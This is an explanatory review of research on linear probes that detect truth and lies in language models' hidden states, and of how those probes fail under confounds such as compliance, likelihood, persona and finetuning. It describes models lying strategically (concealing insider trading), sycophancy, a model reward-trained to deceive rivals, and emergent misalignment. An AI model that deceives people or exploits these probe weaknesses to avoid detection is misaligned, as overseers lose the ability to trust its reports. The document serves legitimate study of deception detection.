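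For the expectation-inverted lies, the model was prompted to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. True statements broke this instruction, so they counted as lies, and false statements counted as honest. The last three datasets came from earlier research and contained lies that models had told to reach a goal, for example while concealing insider trading.

The main experiments used a logistic regression on the average hidden state of the reply, at layer 33 of Llama 3.3 70B. Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on new examples from its own domain. Probes trained on any one of the five kinds of truth also worked well on the other four and on some of the goal-directed lies, but they scored about 0.55 on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies. A probe trained on the expectation-inverted lies scored about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth, which means it usually ranked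 true and false examples in the wrong order. But a single probe trained on all the domains did about as well on each as the best individual probe.

The probes' failure on sycophantic lies has two possible explanations. The model may still represent its original answer as correct in a way that the probes miss, or it may now represent the new answer as correct, which is not unreasonable when someone who claims to be a physics professor disagrees with the original. The new answer is a lie only in the first case. Ying and colleagues got much the same result when they used only questions that the model had first answered correctly. This restriction ensures that the new answer is false, but not that the model represents it as false.

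Llama's sycophancy rate was only 8.5%, and it was lower when the model was confident or correct. The examples of sycophancy therefore come disproportionately from questions on which its first answer was uncertain or wrong.

Ying and colleagues also compared chat models with the base models they were trained from. Probes trained on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional truth detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of Llama 70B and 8B, compared with 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. They suggest this drop may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic, but the comparison cannot establish this because chat training changes much else. For the Qwen models, the difference appeared only when the probes had a stronger penalty on large weights.

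### What the angle between two probes measures

An ordinary cosine weights every dimension of the hidden state equally, although most dimensions hardly vary in the data. Suppose hidden states consist of two numbers, and the first varies by about 1 from statement to statement but the second by only 0.01. Two probes with directions (1, 5) and (1, −5) then rank almost all statements in the same order, because the second number varies too little to affect most of the ranking. Yet their cosine is −0.92, which suggests that the directions are nearly opposite.

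Ying and colleagues instead used the Mahalanobis cosine, which weights each direction by how much the test data vary along it:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / √(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A · w_Bᵀ Σ w_B)

Here w_A and w_B are the two probes' directions and Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states in the test data. In the example, the result is 0.995. Across all pairs of datasets, this measure explained 98% of the variance in how well a probe transferred, whereas the ordinary cosine explained 56%.

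The near-perfect fit is largely expected. The term w_Aᵀ Σ w_B is the covariance between the two probes' scores on the test data, so the whole formula is the correlation between those scores. Probe B, trained on the test domain, ranks its examples almost perfectly. If probe A's scores correlate strongly with B's, A must rank the examples well too, and if the correlation is zero, A will usually be near chance. The measure is useful for describing how two probes agree, but it cannot predict whether a probe will work in a domain without labels, because computing it requires a probe already trained there.

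It does weaken any argument based only on ordinary cosines, including the claim that directions for different tasks are unrelated because they are nearly at right angles. It does not affect the transfer failures that Azizian and colleagues measured.

### What joint training can establish

Ying and colleagues take the jointly trained probe's success as confirmation that domain-general truth directions exist. In one sense this must be right, because the probe's own direction works in every domain. But such a direction could exist even if the domains shared nothing, for example if true and false statements in domain A differed only along the first dimension, e₁, and those in domain B only along the second, e₂.

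| Statement | Hidden state | Score along e₁ | Score along e₂ | Score along e₁ + e₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, domain A | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| False, domain A | (−1, 0) | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| True, domain B | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| False, domain B | (0, −1) | 0 | −1 | −1 |

A probe trained on A learns e₁ and gives every statement in B the same score, for an AUROC of 0.5. A probe trained on B fails on A in the same way. A probe trained on both learns e₁ + e₂ and makes no mistakes, even though the two domains share no feature.

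This generalises. If d₁ to d_k are the differences between the average true and the average false hidden state in *k* domains, and none of them is a combination of the others, some direction *w* satisfies

w · dᵢ = 1 for every i

because these are *k* equations with thousands of unknowns. Llama 3.3 70B has hidden states of 8,192 numbers, and the study had ten domains. Noise can still make a joint probe fail in practice, but its success does not require a shared signal. One could replace the labels in domain B with past and present tense, and e₁ + e₂ would then "detect" truth in one domain and tense in the other.

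Testing the joint probe on a domain left out of its training distinguishes the two possibilities. In the toy case, the probe would get an AUROC of 0.5 on a third domain that differs along e₃, whereas a shared direction would carry over. Ying and colleagues tested their joint probe on new examples from the domains it had been trained on. Azizian and colleagues left a task out, and their probes performed substantially worse. They also found that adding up the seven separately trained probes worked about as well as training one probe on all seven datasets, as the toy case predicts.

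Other evidence suggests that some truth signal is shared. According to Ying and colleagues, a 2024 study by Junteng Liu and others found that probes trained on one dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy on others, but that training on more than 40 varied datasets made them transfer robustly, so six training datasets may have been too few. The toy case also cannot explain the transfer among the five kinds of truth, because a probe trained only on facts about fictional characters could not work on definitions unless the two shared something.

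To find out how much different kinds of truth share directions in the hidden states, Ying and colleagues removed everything that a linear probe could use to detect one kind, then trained new probes on the remaining kinds. These probes were still nearly perfect in their own domains, but they now failed on some of the others, depending on which kind had been erased and which the probe had been trained on. Some directions therefore seem to be shared by several domains but not all.

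In another experiment, they used iterative nullspace projection, the removal method from amnesic probing, to find a series of joint directions. The first five each worked across all domains, and the accuracy of the first ranged from 0.85 (logical truths) to 1.00 (insider trading). After removing these directions and others that groups of domains shared, they still found directions that worked in a single domain and were close to chance in most others. These single-domain directions are more informative than the five general ones, each of which could again be a sum of unrelated parts.

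The spectrum hypothesis fits the mixed transfer results better than either of its rivals, but it would also fit almost any other results. It can be tested only through specific claims about which domains share directions. The best supported of these claims is that the five kinds of truth partially overlap.

Steering gave no evidence that the model uses the general direction. The researchers shifted the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B along each direction as it processed 1,024 factual questions. They measured how much this changed the difference between two log-probabilities, that of the right answer minus that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Directions for single domains raised this difference by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. These effects are small, since a rise of 0.05 multiplies the odds of the right answer over the wrong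 one by about 1.05.

The single-domain directions mostly made the wrong answer less likely, while the general direction made both answers more likely, especially the wrong one. In an explanation very close to the toy case, Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a superposition of specific ones and that only the specific ones influence the output.

### Statements that take more steps to check

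Most truth probes have been tested on statements that a model can check by recalling one fact. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) kept the subject constant and made the statements harder to check. Their simplest statements place one city in one country. Harder ones join two such claims with "and" or give a count, such as "Exactly 2 of these cities are in Germany" followed by a list of five cities. A second series used equations with one, two or three operations, in which the false results were off by at most ten.

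They trained a linear probe at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B on the hidden state at the final full stop. For simple facts, the probes were nearly perfect from the early or middle layers onwards. Arithmetic and counting became decodable only in later layers, by which point the model has presumably computed a result. The table gives some of the AUROCs; the transfer figures are from layer 25.

| Training statements | Test statements | AUROC |
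|---|---|---|
| Count over two cities | Count over two cities | about 1.0 |
| Count over five cities | Count over five cities | 0.82 |
| Count over two cities | Count over five cities | 0.57 |
| Equations with one operation | Simple facts about cities | 0.96 |
| Equations with two operations | Equations with three operations | below 0.65 |

In one experiment, the number of steps limited transfer more than the subject did. A probe for one-step arithmetic transferred to geography, but a probe for counting two cities nearly failed on counting five. Accuracy fell as soon as the list had three cities, and longer lists made little further difference. With two cities, the model can check whether both are in a given country without counting.

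The drop from 1.0 to 0.82 may reflect the model's limits more than the probe's. Poulis and colleagues did not test whether Llama could judge these statements correctly when asked. If it cannot, its hidden states contain no correct verdict to decode, and the labels do not match the model's own judgments. The model's limits would not explain the further drop from 0.82 to 0.57, since the hidden states were the same and only the probe's training data differed. Harder statements are also longer, so the researchers could not rule out an effect of length.

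Transfer also depends on the layer. In layers 4 to 10, a probe trained on affirmative statements almost always ranked false negated statements above true ones, but in the middle layers it worked on negated statements. Bürger and colleagues' polarity-sensitive direction was about as strong as the general one at layer 12, the layer they had studied, and faded in later layers. Their two-dimensional account may therefore describe one stage in the model's processing.

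Asking a question before the statement also changed the result. When the prompt began with "Is the following correct?" and ended with "Answer:", the directions for simple facts became almost orthogonal to those from the bare statements. Probes for one-step arithmetic then transferred perfectly to simple facts, and probes for two-step arithmetic rose from weak transfer to 0.96. Transfer did not improve for the harder counting tasks. Answering the question requires the model to work out whether the statement is true, which processing a bare statement generally does not.

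### When truth and the prescribed answer coincide

A probe can also fail in a new setting because its training data never separated truth from what normally accompanies it. Jayabahu (2026) studied this in *The Truth Was Never Gone* with a game. The prompt gives the model a secret value, 0 or 1, and someone asks for it. The model should tell an ally the true value and a rival the opposite. The letters that stand for 0 and 1 change on every trial, so a probe cannot succeed by predicting the letter.

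A researcher who wants a lie detector might train a truth probe on honest conversations, here those with allies, and apply it to rivals. With allies, however, the true value and the prescribed answer are always the same. Write *t* for the true value and *a* for the prescribed answer, both coded as 1 or −1, and suppose that the probe's score is a mixture of the two:

s = αt + βa

For allies, a = t, so the score is (α + β)t, and any mixture with α + β above zero classifies them perfectly. For rivals, a = −t, so the score is (α − β)t. The AUROC for truth is 1 if α is larger than β, 0 if β is larger, and 0.5 if they are equal. The training data doesn't determine which of these will happen. The same algebra applies to a probe trained only on affirmative statements and tested on negated ones.

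Jayabahu rewarded Gemma 2 9B for playing the game well until it answered every rival falsely. Over three training runs, probes trained only on allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 on rivals at the last layer. Probes trained on allies and rivals together had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same hidden states, so the low score does not show that the model had learned to hide the truth. The probes trained only on allies detected the prescribed answer almost perfectly. The prescribed answer to a rival is the false one, so scoring the probes on it reverses the labels and gives an AUROC of 1 − 0.006, or 0.994.

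The mixed probes had about twice as many training examples, including labelled ones from rivals, so separating the two labels may not explain the whole improvement. The probe may also have found a copy of the secret value, which the prompt states. In another version of the game, the model had to infer the value by comparing two quantities. A mixed probe on a model instructed to deceive was at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 in later layers, which is hard to explain by copying. Reward training did not teach any model to play this version, so the near-zero result is untested in it.

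Shifting the hidden states of the reward-trained Gemma along the mixed probe's direction made it answer truthfully in at most 2 of 1,000 cases. The direction was excellent for detecting truth but had little effect on the output, as with the general direction in Ying and colleagues' steering test.

The algebra also applies to the expectation-inverted lies. A true statement complies with "Please tell me a fact", but it disobeys an instruction to play a dishonest person and then counts as a lie. A probe for truth alone should therefore score near 0 on that dataset, and a probe for compliance alone near 1. The observed score of about 0.55 suggests that the probe picks up truth and compliance in nearly equal parts.

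The jointly trained probe has to rate true statements as honest in one setting and as lies in the other, so it cannot be a detector of plain truth. Its labels on those datasets are better described as "doing what the prompt calls for" than as "truth".

### Likelihood, a persona's beliefs and compliance

True replies are usually more probable than false ones, and they usually agree with the beliefs of whatever character the model is playing and comply with the instructions. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) built a test for each of these three properties, in which the false reply has the property and the true reply lacks it.

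- **Likelihood.** A long series of earlier questions rewards false answers with points, and the model mostly answers falsely. For the next question, the false answer is then always the more probable one.
- **Persona's belief.** The prompt assigns the model the role of Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13, but leaves it free to agree or disagree with her. The true reply is 42.
- **Compliance.** The prompt demands an answer in square brackets. The true reply to 7 + 6 is "(13)", which has the wrong brackets, and the false reply is "[11]". Other examples demand round brackets, so the type of bracket gives nothing away.

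The researchers also collected 8,916 replies from three models, half from the model as an ordinary assistant and half from the same model playing one of 15 characters, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician or a wizard from Harry Potter. They count a reply as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as an assistant. Under a different definition, a flat-earther who calls the Earth flat would be sincerely mistaken rather than lying, but the researchers chose theirs with safety in mind, since the user is misinformed either way.

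In the original data, every false reply follows a character's prompt and every true one follows the assistant's, so a probe could succeed by detecting the prompt. In a stricter version, the researchers placed both true and false replies after the character's prompt. The table shows AUROC on Llama 3.3 70B for five earlier probes, described by their training data, and for the researchers' own probe.

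| Training data | Original prompts | Same prompt | Likelihood | Persona's belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, plain text | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements as chat replies | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
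| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Two of the probes performed well when the prompt revealed the answer, but worse than chance when it did not. Both were trained on data in which instructions to lie or to be honest predicted the label. RAGTruth has the same fault, and Dubanowska and colleagues could match published detectors on it with a rule whose only input was the task.

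The compliance test was the hardest. No earlier probe scored above 0.4 on it, apart from one that tended to rank replies backwards on other tests too. The probes rated the false answer in the correct brackets above the true answer in the wrong ones. Even the probe trained on plain statements did this, although its training data contained no instructions. This may be because models encode a broad sense of a reply being wrong that covers errors of both fact and form.

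The new probe is trained on the simple statements plus examples in which the prompt orders the model to give the wrong answer to a yes/no question. These examples make up a third of the training data, and their labels still depend on the facts. Truth therefore conflicts with both compliance and likelihood in them. Jayabahu applied the same remedy by including rivals. The new probe's perfect scores on the three artificial tests are unsurprising, since von Klinski and colleagues designed the training data with these confounds in mind. The characters are a fairer test because they differ more from the training data. The new probe scored at least 0.900 on them with all three models, and its worst results were on fictional characters.

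A probe can pass all three tests and still fail elsewhere. On Gemma 4 31B, the probe that relies on "Did you lie?" was nearly perfect on the likelihood, persona's belief and compliance tests, but scored 0.171 when both replies followed the character's prompt. Some other confound must be affecting that result, but the researchers have not identified it.

### Playing a character and changing a view

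These tests treat a character's false claims as lies, but the model's own stance might change as it plays the part. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* examined this with 15 historical characters, including Darwin, and with claims that people of the time accepted but that are now known to be false, such as the claim that light waves travel through a "luminiferous aether". The researchers scaled the truth probe's scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1, then measured how far the scores for these outdated claims moved when the model took on a character.

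Prompting Llama 3.3 70B to play the characters, or giving it examples of biographical facts, changed what it said but had little effect on the scores. Three kinds of finetuning had different effects. The simplest trained the model on 300 in-character answers. The second, Open Character Training, trains the model to prefer in-character answers to its own and then to describe itself as the character. The third trained the model on bad medical advice and produced emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful material makes a model behave badly in general.

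The researchers also had the model assert a false claim. They then challenged the model to see whether it would defend the claim, and asked it questions whose answers depend on the claim.

| Finetuning | Shift towards "true" | Defends the claim | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

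The last row covers different claims from the other rows. Its shift is measured on statements that deny atrocities or endorse the people behind them, and its other two figures cover a wider range of false statements. Even so, a model that plays Darwin after simple finetuning seems to keep its modern view of the facts, while the other two methods change more than how the model speaks.

Probe scores were weakly linked to behaviour on individual statements. After the simple finetuning, the model defended about 7% of claims with probe scores one standard deviation below average and about 27% of those one standard deviation above.

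After the simple finetuning, the old beliefs scored 0.43, only 0.05 higher than before, so they must have started at about 0.38. The probe therefore scored claims about the aether well above ordinary falsehoods even before the model played any character. These claims are plausible and appear in many old texts, so the probe is probably responding in part to plausibility, and its absolute scores should be read with caution.

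The choice of layer may explain an apparent conflict with von Klinski and colleagues, whose plain-text probe at layer 18 scored only 0.628 on chat replies from the same model. In the role-playing study, a similar probe worked well in the chat format at layer 56 but was at chance at layers 24 to 30.

A researcher comparing a model before and after finetuning must also decide whether to keep the old probe or train a new one. Jayabahu shows how much this choice can matter, using Llama 3.1 8B with a changed system prompt. A probe kept from the original prompt and one retrained for the new prompt were both perfectly accurate on held-out allies. On the same rivals, the old probe had an AUROC of 0.986 and the retrained one had an AUROC of 0.080. A researcher who had only the retrained probe might have concluded that the new prompt had reversed the model's representation of truth.

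The role-playing study retrained its probe for each finetuned model, so its results are open to the same doubt. The study therefore repeated the main comparisons with the original probe. The shift under emergent misalignment was as large or larger, and Open Character Training still raised the old beliefs relative to falsehoods the character would have rejected.

A third finding, that Open Character Training lowers the scores of modern truths the character's era would have rejected, appeared with retrained probes but not with the original probe. After the training, the model denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often, but it is unclear whether its hidden states also came to represent those truths as false, because the result depends on the probe.
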